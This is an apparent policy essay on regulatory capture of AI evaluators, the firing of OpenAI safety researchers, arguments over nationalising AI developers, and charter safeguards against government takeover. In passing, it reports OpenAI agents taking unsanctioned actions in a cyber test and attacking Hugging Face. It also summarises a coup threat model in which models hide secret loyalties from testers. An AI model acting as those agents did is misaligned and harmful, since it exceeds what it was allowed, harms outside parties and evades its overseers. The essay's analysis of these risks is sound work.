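| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
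| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials defer to admired companies | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals at the expense of others. A common complaint in Washington is almost the opposite, that large developers want strict rules to crush small ones.

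These early counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it changed a rule. Experts who follow lobbying for a living are also more likely to mention lobbying. The study was published before the Trump administration returned to office, so it offers little evidence about pressure from the White House.

Newer work has mostly added arguments rather than measurements. *Law Proofing the Future* cites Thomas Metcalf's 2025 article on AI safety and capture for the view that fast innovation, concentrated resources and companies' superior information make AI unusually vulnerable to capture. It warns that rushing to regulate may expose the public to capture, whereas Wei's interviewees mostly feared that capture would prevent regulation. Both could be right about different companies. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that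 developers can use safety work, including evaluations, to steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

Written records would provide better evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies how regulators receive evidence through public comments. This approach is promising because comments have named senders and can be compared with the final rule, while phone calls and private briefings leave much less to study.

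### Three evaluators, five questions

Three of the best-known bodies that test frontier models are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Britain's AI Security Institute, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Five questions show where each is exposed to capture.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Congress, through the Commerce Department | The British government | Donors, and the EU under a small contract |
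| Who appoints and dismisses its leaders? | The Commerce Department | Its parent department | Its own board |
| Who grants access to models? | Developers, under voluntary agreements | Developers, voluntarily | Developers, one agreement at a time |
| Who may publish? | The centre, under its department | The institute, under its department | METR, within terms it agrees with developers |
| Who can compel a developer? | Not the centre; the president can demand some information | Nobody at the institute | Nobody at METR |

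Developers could deny all three bodies access. Ministers control the money and the top jobs at two of them, and have some influence over the third, METR, because its donors include the UK AI Security Institute.

### The American centre and the White House

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the Commerce Department set it up inside its standards agency, NIST. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, shortly after Trump took office. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new remit gave more weight to national security risks, foreign models and protecting American companies from foreign regulation.

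None of that is capture, because voters had chosen a president sceptical of AI regulation and Lutnick announced the change publicly. The centre also kept doing serious work. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, it holds voluntary agreements with the frontier developers and has a mandate to lead tests of dangerous cyber and biological capabilities.

The executive order of June 2026 nevertheless gave CAISI only a minor role. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", while NIST is only consulted on the classified benchmark and the voluntary testing framework. OpenAI and others in the industry lobbied to keep the evaluation work in a civilian agency and give CAISI a more central role.

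A company's lobbying over who will test it is reason for suspicion, but the public might also prefer a standards agency to an intelligence agency. The intelligence agency publishes less and belongs to the department that had just blacklisted one of the developers. OpenAI clearly acted with intent, but the case fails the Carpenter and Moss tests for capture at two points, because the government did not do what OpenAI asked and doing so would not obviously have hurt the public.

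The greater worry is that the White House reportedly asked that the centre's staff report informally to one of its offices. A president may direct executive agencies, but an informal reporting line leaves few records. An official could use it to ask for a gentler description of a friendly company's model or a harsher one of a critic's. A technical finding from a respected laboratory would have been much harder for Anthropic to challenge than the Pentagon's hurried memo. For now this is only an opportunity for capture, as no evidence has emerged that anyone has asked the centre to change a result.

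A power to demand information would make the government less dependent on developers' goodwill. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, point out that the president already has one. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows surveys of industrial capacity, and they propose using it every quarter to ask developers what their best models can do, including models used only internally. They also want Congress to give NIST more money. Both measures would help against capture by companies. But the survey power belongs to the president, and the answers may stay confidential, so the surveys would also give the White House detailed knowledge of every developer that outsiders could not check.

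### Britain's institute

Britain also set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, out of a taskforce with £100 million of public money. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit to serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. Later that year its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

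Kyle announced the new name together with a partnership in which Anthropic would explore using Claude in public services. A government can properly want good software, but the institute's staff work for one that also hopes to attract AI companies and so has a reason not to embarrass them. The institute also has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

The institute has still published awkward findings. A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, records that on 4 August 2026 the institute revealed two unsanctioned actions by agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. During a cybersecurity test, the agents had engaged with real external accounts and services, which the task did not require. If OpenAI had captured the institute, the institute would have had a strong reason not to disclose this. The disclosure is not conclusive, because OpenAI was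 already in trouble over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and one more incident did it relatively little further harm. A better test would be whether the institute publishes a bad result about a model that a company is about to release, at a time when ministers want that company to invest in Britain.

### METR

METR has done more than most evaluators to avoid taking money from the companies it evaluates. It reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from frontier developers' employees. Its funding comes from foundations, individual donors and a technical assistance contract with the EU's AI Office. The main exception is that developers give it significant free use of their models, which it needs for research and testing.

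Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry on a charity-data site, lists revenue of $13.6 million and spending of $8.2 million. That leaves a comfortable margin for a charity, but the budget is tiny for supervising companies worth close to a trillion dollars each. The entry names three board members, who could dismiss METR's managers, and one of them is its founder, Barnes. A board like this protects METR from outsiders fairly well, but leaves few people to object if its managers became too close to a developer.

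Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. The essay adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

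The point about authority is the strongest, because METR cannot stay in a building after its host asks it to leave, however good its staff's character. The argument about social ties is weaker evidence of capture. It shows that METR's staff might go easy on a developer, but Gyges would still need an example of a finding they softened. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, written with Redwood Research, another safety research group, suggests the opposite. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) credits the report with revealing the scale of the attack and how badly the agents behaved.

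### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak handled METR's technical questions inside OpenAI during that investigation. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues: Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

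Each gives a different account of the reason. Korbak says a manager told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang's case concerned an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

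In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a press article about models that are harder to monitor. They write that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way, and that conduct it had treated as normal in September became grounds for dismissal. They feared the company would use their departure as an excuse to end its work with METR or give auditors less access.

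OpenAI rejects this. It said publicly that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

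OpenAI's last statement, that the problems went beyond the work with an evaluator, presumably means they included that work, which partly supports Korbak's account of what he heard. It doesn't settle whether he did anything wrong. A company investigating a security breach has good reasons to control what information gets out, and an employee can break a sensible rule while trying to help an auditor. OpenAI has not published the policies in question or any example of a violation, so outsiders have three detailed accounts and a general denial from the company. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees, but without more detail outsiders can't check which side is right.

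The dismissals are not enough to show capture. OpenAI did dismiss the three, and they allege a motive. But no METR finding is known to have changed as a result, and the report on the attack came out in late August, before the dismissals. The episode does show that an evaluator depends heavily on people the company can dismiss. METR cannot protect employees who answer its questions frankly, and Korbak's former colleagues now have to guess how frank they are allowed to be.

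The three also complicate the idea that overseers become friendlier to companies by moving between employers. Wang had led a team at Britain's institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, another outside evaluator. If their account is right, the company disliked that they kept working as evaluators do after joining it.

### What the evaluators were allowed to do next

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman promised something similar at OpenAI on 12 September. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

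On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. So it did not use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but the fear that it would narrow access was better founded. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but also finds the access much more restrictive than promised. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under its accord with the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge.

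Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether models try to undermine the people controlling them, and whether anyone would notice. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind so far, though METR sets its own priorities within that run.

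The publication terms are better than a sceptic might expect. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

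This last right is valuable because a public refusal is embarrassing and the evaluator can report it without penalty. But OpenAI still controls the most useful source, which is what its employees say. If an employee mentions that a test was skipped and Apollo can't confirm this in the records, readers may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm an unspecified statement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also covers disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, so it at least acknowledges the problem of later jobs.

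GovAI, a research organisation, had recommended stronger terms two months earlier. Its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls for continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for escalating serious concerns. With a four-month pilot, the developer can easily drop an evaluator it dislikes by not renewing.

Goodfire's position is the most delicate. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good as a separate company. If so, in terms of the collusion condition, its owners gave up an enormous reward, which is decent evidence that they value independence. But a possible sale at that price is a far larger temptation than any job offer to an individual evaluator. A charity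 such as METR doesn't face that temptation because it has no shares to sell.

### Advisers and investors with outside interests

Governments also take advice from people with stakes in the industry. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the German industrial group Siemens, as its envoy for industrial AI. Stan (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*, reported that the appointment came weeks after Siemens had helped roll back parts of the EU's AI Act. Critics objected that the Commission was giving policy influence to the lobby that had just weakened the rules.

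Defenders of the appointment can say that an envoy only advises, and that someone who has run large industrial companies knows what stops factories from using AI. That is a good reason to consult Snabe, but a weaker reason to give the chair of an interested company an official title. The appointment creates a conflict of interest, but there is no decision yet to judge, and it can't have caused the rollback, which came before it. The rollback is a stronger case for capture, because policy changed in the way Siemens had wanted and worked for. Anyone alleging capture would still have to show that the old rules served the public better, which supporters of the rollback deny.

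Britain's sovereign AI fund is open to a similar complaint. In 2025 the government chose James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, to chair the unit behind the fund. A venture investor may well be better than a civil servant at picking start-ups. Recusal deals with the clearest conflict of interest, in which public money goes to a company the chair's firm already owns. It does less about rivals of those companies, or about start-ups the firm might want to buy into later. Publishing each recusal next to the investment it concerned would let outsiders see how often conflicts come up. Unless there is a decision that favoured Balderton at the public's expense, the complaint shows only that there was an opportunity for favouritism.

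Like the proposed American stakes, the fund gives the government a reason to be lenient with AI companies, because its own testing institute may have to publish findings that reduce the value of the government's investments.

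## Arguments for and against public control of AI developers

Public control of an AI developer can mean that the state owns it, that officials decide what it may build or release, or that it must follow a general law that also binds its competitors. Arguments made for ownership often support only a milder form of control, and some of the strongest critics of ownership would accept general laws.

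### The case for public ownership

The democratic argument for public control starts from the fact that nobody elected the people who run AI companies. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, writes that AI will affect every American, while a handful of billionaires develop it "with virtually no democratic input". Voters cannot remove Sam Altman, Elon Musk or Anthropic's trustees the way they can remove a senator. Sanders wants the public to use its shares and board seats to block decisions that hurt people and push for ones that help them.

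The objection that nobody elected the founders of AI companies applies even if they are wise and honest. But voters choose a president for many reasons, and few of them think about which models a company should release. The US also has only about 4% of the world's population, so someone in Lagos who uses ChatGPT would have no more say over OpenAI under a US government fund than under Altman.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known national security argument for public control in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that no start-up could keep superhuman AI safe from foreign spies, and predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* adds that a company that withholds a model as too dangerous for general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos, has "already conceded the central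 premise behind state control". OpenAI accepts part of the case for public control in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which points out that only the federal government has classified intelligence and deep expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological defence.

All of this supports giving the government early access to models, and perhaps some authority over releases. It is a weaker reason for the government to own the developer, since the United States buys its fighter jets from private companies and still decides who else may have them.

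Sanders also argues that the public should share in AI companies' profits, because the companies trained their models on books, code, art and conversations that millions of other people produced, mostly without paying them. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for taking more than half the stock, and says that executives who predict devastating effects on people's livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Continues to Be Only Democrat Willing to Govern on AI* also favours full nationalisation, arguing that owners intent on getting rich will never put the public first.

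OpenAI and Anthropic partly agree with Sanders about sharing the profits, and he quotes proposals from both for public wealth funds with a stake in AI. But sharing profits doesn't require voting rights, and his own examples are good precedents for paying a dividend but poor ones for running a company. Alaska pays residents a dividend from its oil revenues. Norway's fund, worth more than $2 trillion, invests only abroad and may normally hold no more than 10% of a company's voting shares.

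### The case against

Adam Thierer makes the free-market case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects to "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, and to "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships, so he opposes the Trump administration's ideas as well as Sanders's. He argues that people find out which ideas work through competition, and that officials who co-owned AI companies would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and would do so on political grounds.

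Thierer's argument is strongest on research, where nobody knows in advance what will work. The Cairo Review describes the same problem in China, whose government could take over a laboratory far more easily than the US government could. China has held back partly because a nationalised laboratory might lose its best researchers and fall behind. A defender of public control could point out that the US government paid for the network that became the internet, but it mostly let universities and contractors design that network, which supports public funding more than public management.

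Ownership would also give the state a stronger reason to regulate gently. The Treasury already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. If it also owned half the shares, its claim on profits would rise to about 60% (21% in tax, plus half of the remaining 79%).

There is some evidence that governments regulate public bodies less effectively than private ones. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private bodies covered by two US environmental laws, on clean air and safe drinking water. The public ones broke the law more often and were less likely to face penalties. AI laboratories differ greatly from power plants and waterworks, but the regulator of a publicly controlled laboratory would be in much the same awkward position of having to police another part of government.

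### Could a government use AI to stay in power?

The gravest objection is that a government in control of the most capable models could use them to escape democratic control altogether. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. A leader who wants to seize power illegally, or to stay in office illegally, has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials. Some of them refuse, and refusals have stopped coups.
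2. Advanced AI could do much of their work, such as watching opponents, censoring the press, planning operations and eventually fighting.
3. Whoever controls a developer could train models to obey one leader, hide that loyalty from testers, or keep the strongest models from everyone else.
4. A small group could therefore take power that it could never have taken with human helpers alone.

The argument assumes that AI can replace the people who would have refused to cooperate. AI is much closer to replacing analysts and censors than soldiers, so in the near future an elected government that gradually entrenches itself is a more plausible danger than an armed takeover by robots.

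It also assumes that models reliably obey whoever controls them. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, which suggests that models don't always obey, though a would-be autocrat might not notice the problem until too late. Finally, it assumes that opponents lack comparable AI. Having several competing developers provides some protection against this, but a government would remove that protection if it merged them into a single national project.

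Davidson and his colleagues worry about company executives as well as heads of state, so they argue against any concentrated control of AI, whether by a single government laboratory or by a private company that answers to one founder. Sanders's bill would leave the companies separate but give one commission half the votes at each of them. Fewer people would therefore need to agree, even though there would be more owners.

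A government can also misuse a developer's models without owning the developer, since a contract for "all lawful uses" may be enough if surveillance laws are weak. For that reason, some proposals restrict the state directly. Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, lists suggestions from Dario Amodei, including limits on the domestic use of autonomous weapons, restrictions on data brokers and safeguards on government use of AI.

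### Soft nationalisation

Thierer uses "soft nationalisation" to mean shared ownership. Others use it for the prediction that the US government will gain control of AI developers through many partial measures, each a response to a security concern, and will take one over completely only as a last resort. These measures could include reporting duties, tests, limits on customers, officials placed inside companies and seats on boards. No single measure would look like nationalisation, but after enough of them a private company would do little without government approval.

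The Cairo Review expects this to happen in stages. By December 2026 the record was mixed.

| Predicted step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Officials demand to know what developers are building | President Biden ordered developers to report on powerful models in 2023; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025; federal testing has since been voluntary |
| Officials decide who may use a model | The government had access to Anthropic's Fable 5 restricted for a time in June 2026 |
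| Military and intelligence agencies depend on developers and get priority | The National Security Agency uses Mythos, but the Pentagon dropped Anthropic; no official has requisitioned a model |
| The state takes shares or board seats | Officials discussed donated shares, but no deal with a developer has emerged |
| The state takes over a company | This has not happened |

The Fable 5 episode fits the prediction best. According to The Cairo Review, the government believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, but gave Anthropic no evidence or details. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. That month's executive order gave officials no power to block a release, but they restricted one anyway. By the standards of published law and independent appeal, the decision was poorly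 made, even if the security worry was real.

Such interventions are expensive. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted by Willison (2026), explains that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market, before competitors catch up. If that period lasted five months, a five-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of it. An official who can cause such a delay with a phone call has considerable power over the company. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) noted that Chinese developers would not face the same limit.

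The prediction was less accurate about steady growth. Trump gave up a reporting power that Biden had already used, and the Pentagon pushed a leading developer away when the theory predicted it would pull the company closer. The theory is also so broad that almost any official act seems to confirm it. Still, it has been more accurate so far than the prediction of a single national project, though Aschenbrenner's deadline for that is still a year or two away.

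Governments may take more control of AI developers after a shock. The Cairo Review lists a model crossing a widely recognised danger threshold as a likely trigger. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack needs impractical amounts of computing, so this may not be the shock that leads to more control, but events of this kind are worth watching.

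### One law for every frontier developer

On the same day, Amodei published an outline for legislation that would leave developers in private hands and give the government power over all of them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks the industry has to slow down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describe what the law would contain:

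- **Risk assessments.** Developers would assess each frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Outside testing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run if the risk was unacceptable.
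- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outsiders the employee-like access that Amodei promised at Anthropic in September.
- **A speed limit.** A much more capable model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the length as 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing.** A qualified agency would block models that reached set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

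Parekh describes the powers over testing and pacing as close to "a license to train", which seems fair. They go well beyond those in an earlier draft bill from Anthropic. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported in October that the draft limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks.

OpenAI's June blueprint is much less strict than Amodei's plan, which would let the government stop a model even if its maker insisted it was safe. OpenAI's plan would require a federal evaluation before the most capable models go on sale, but the evaluators could only recommend changes. If they missed their deadline, the company could release the model without penalty, so an underfunded testing centre would not hold it up.

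Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to guard against abuse and prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The Pentagon's blacklisting and the restriction on Fable 5 give him reason to ask. A general law with published criteria would be a clear improvement on both, but it would also give officials, including any with a grudge against a company, a lawful way to stop that company's most important project.

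### Is the proposal regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture. As quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he argued that tests and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but smaller companies cannot. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million.

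The objection depends heavily on whom the law covers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's complaint about a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training computation, about a hundredth of what leading models use. If a leading model cost $2 billion to train, one at the threshold might cost about $20 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. That price will fall as chips improve, so Sacks is right that a threshold based on computation alone would catch more companies every year.

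Amodei had answered the general charge in August. He said the rules Anthropic supports slow the leading laboratories and leave room for smaller rivals, because they exempt companies below set levels of revenue or training spending, according to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026). A framework from Anthropic (2026) two months earlier did include such thresholds. Most of Sacks's objection would disappear if the final law applied only to companies that exceed both a computation threshold and a high revenue threshold. Sacks seems to agree in part, since he wrote in October that some ideas in Anthropic's draft "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). However, exempting small companies has a drawback, because safety advocates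 also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Freezing every developer in place would benefit the leader, but the proposed waiting period would apply first to whoever had the strongest model, which gives rivals time to catch up. Amodei also agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation, since one company that defects can endanger the public.

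The charge of capture fails for now by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's standard, because no law has changed. Anthropic's intent is at least open to question, since it is lobbying for rules that would govern its competitors. But a company that wanted to capture its regulator would probably ask for different terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. Those terms would cost Anthropic money. OpenAI, by contrast, wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

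When David Sacks says that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, he is complaining about slow bureaucracy more than capture. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks would rather companies slowed down voluntarily if they are worried. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, quotes his answer to Amodei in September: "go ahead, you guys are the frontier". But a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, and competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.

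### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fears were "becoming a panic". If he is right, a power to block training runs would have serious downsides and prevent very little harm. Amodei calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". If so, relying on each company's goodwill looks reckless. Evidence from tests and incidents could narrow the disagreement, especially if outsiders could see more of it.

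Another factual dispute is whether American companies have enough of a lead over China to slow down safely. Two security evaluations that Axios cited in June found that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. Amodei believes that export controls and better security would preserve enough of a lead. That belief will be much easier to check in a year than it is now. The dispute over the cost to small companies is even easier to settle, because the cost depends mostly on how a bill is worded.

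Evidence would not settle other disagreements. Even if everyone accepted that Anthropic's founders would make better decisions about AI than Congress, Sanders could still want Congress to decide, because he thinks people have a right to govern something that will change their lives this much. Thierer could oppose state ownership even if the state were a competent owner, because he values free speech and free enterprise for their own sake. They also disagree about whether the people whose writing trained the models are owed a share of the profits, or whether taxing AI companies like any others is fair enough.

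The coup argument involves both kinds of disagreement. How likely a president is to misuse a powerful model is a hard question of fact. People also disagree, partly because they fear different things, about whether a company that no government can stop would be worse than a government that no citizen can resist. Those who fear the company more will want officials to have the power to block a training run, while those who fear the government more will accept a greater risk of accidents to keep several developers outside its control.

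## Which safeguards would withstand a determined government

A well-written company charter can delay a board takeover by a year or more, and courts can stop officials who act outside the law. Neither protects a developer from a valid statute. Some safeguards free a company from one party only by making it depend on another, which may be just as easy for a government to influence.

### Rules in the charter

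Entrenchment means making a rule hard to change by requiring a large majority or the consent of several parties. A charter might require 80% of the votes and the separate agreement of the company's trustees to change its purpose or how it chooses directors. A government that bought a bare majority of the shares could not then rewrite those rules, but entrenchment does not help if the existing directors give in.

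An entrenched rule also has to cover ways around it, such as merging into a company with a different charter or moving the company's legal home to another state. Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A year later, it used a new Texas law to require shareholders to own at least 3% of its stock before suing its directors on the company's behalf.

A safeguard that certain people can waive works only as long as they refuse to. When the news agency Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, a special share let a group of trustees outvote anyone who threatened its independence, and no shareholder could hold 15% or more. In 2007 the trustees concluded that merging with Thomson would strengthen Reuters, and they may well have been right, but they agreed to waive the 15% limit so that the Thomson family could take control.

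Staggered terms protect sitting directors. If shareholders elect a third of the directors each year and cannot remove the others without cause, a buyer needs two annual meetings to win a majority. Air Products faced this obstacle when it tried to buy Airgas, a rival gas company, against the wishes of Airgas's board. In September 2010 Airgas's shareholders elected three Air Products candidates and voted to hold the next election only four months later. Delaware's Supreme Court struck down the early election because it would have cut the other directors' terms short. A lower court then let Airgas keep a separate defence against large share purchases, and Air Products gave up in February 2011. By then even the three directors Air Products had nominated thought its offer was too low.

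A delay like that would probably frustrate a strategy office with a deadline. It matters less to a government with four years left in office, and it doesn't matter at all if directors resign out of fear.

### Trustees, protective foundations and disclosure

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. A charter could instead let five unconnected bodies, such as a university, a scientific academy and a bar association, each appoint one trustee. A government that won over one trustee would then have no influence over who was appointed next.

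The bodies that appoint trustees also need separate sources of funding. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard, and an official could threaten several American universities with a similar freeze at once. With outside appointment, the company depends on the institutions that choose the trustees rather than on the trustees themselves, so at least one of those institutions should be foreign or have its own endowment.

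Requiring more votes for trustees to act makes it harder for a government to force a decision but easier to block one. If *n* trustees need *q* votes to act, the government must win over *q* of them to force a decision and *n* − *q* + 1 to block it. With five trustees and a simple majority, both numbers are three. If the rule requires four votes, the government needs four trustees to replace the directors, but only two to protect directors it has already won over.

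Dutch companies have a faster defence against share purchases. A company gives an independent foundation the right to buy a large block of preference shares at a low price. If a hostile buyer appears, the foundation buys the shares and can match or outvote the buyer. In August 2013 the Mexican company América Móvil, which owned almost 30% of the Dutch telecoms company KPN, was bidding for the rest. KPN's foundation bought shares carrying nearly half the votes, and América Móvil withdrew its bid in October.

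Dutch courts expect such a defence to be temporary and proportionate, so it allows time for negotiation but can't keep a buyer out permanently. It also gives a great deal of power to a few foundation directors. A government that won them over could control nearly half the votes without buying a share. América Móvil was a foreign company, so its defeat is weak evidence of how the foundation's directors would have behaved if their own government had been the bidder.

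None of these safeguards covers pressure applied privately, such as in a telephone call. A charter could require directors, trustees and executives to log every government demand, and require the company to publish the log after a short delay. Google has published counts of government requests for users' data since 2010. But American national security orders often forbid the recipient to discuss them, and companies may report the number of orders only in wide ranges. A developer under a secrecy order could still send the details to a court or a legislative committee with the right clearance. Disclosure doesn't stop an official from making a threat, but it makes the threat riskier for the official and gives the company evidence if it sues.

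### What central banks show

Central banks offer the best-measured comparison because economists have spent decades scoring the laws that protect their independence. Most governments would like lower interest rates before an election, and many have passed such laws to keep themselves from setting rates. The scores cover who appoints and dismisses the bank's leaders, who sets its goals, how much it may lend to the government, and who controls its budget.

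Romelli (2024) counted 370 reforms between 1923 and 2023 that changed a central bank's independence score, of which 91, about a quarter, reduced it. For the period after 2016, IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt, cites 35 increases and only 7 reductions.

Whether the laws work is harder to establish, because a government that strengthens its central bank may already be determined to fight inflation. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025), in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, tried to separate the effect of the law from that of the government's intentions, using data from 155 countries. They used pressure from reforms elsewhere in the same region, which can push a government to reform regardless of its own plans. Greater central bank independence led to slower growth in the money supply, relative to the economy, over the following decade. The method is imperfect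 because neighbouring countries also share economic conditions. The effect was significant in democracies but not in autocracies, which suggests that a protective law works only where courts, voters and the press can punish a government for ignoring it.

Strong legal protection doesn't always prevent political pressure. Jung and colleagues cite a study of 118 central banks in the 2010s, in which about 10% came under political pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal protection. If each year's risk were independent, a governor with an eight-year term would have a 57% chance of facing pressure at least once (1 − 0.9⁸). The true figure is probably lower, because some banks come under pressure repeatedly.

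*Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) surveys the research and concludes that government pressure frequently causes central banks to change their policies. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) cites evidence that pressure for looser policy tends to precede higher inflation, though governments may also push hardest when inflation was going to rise anyway.

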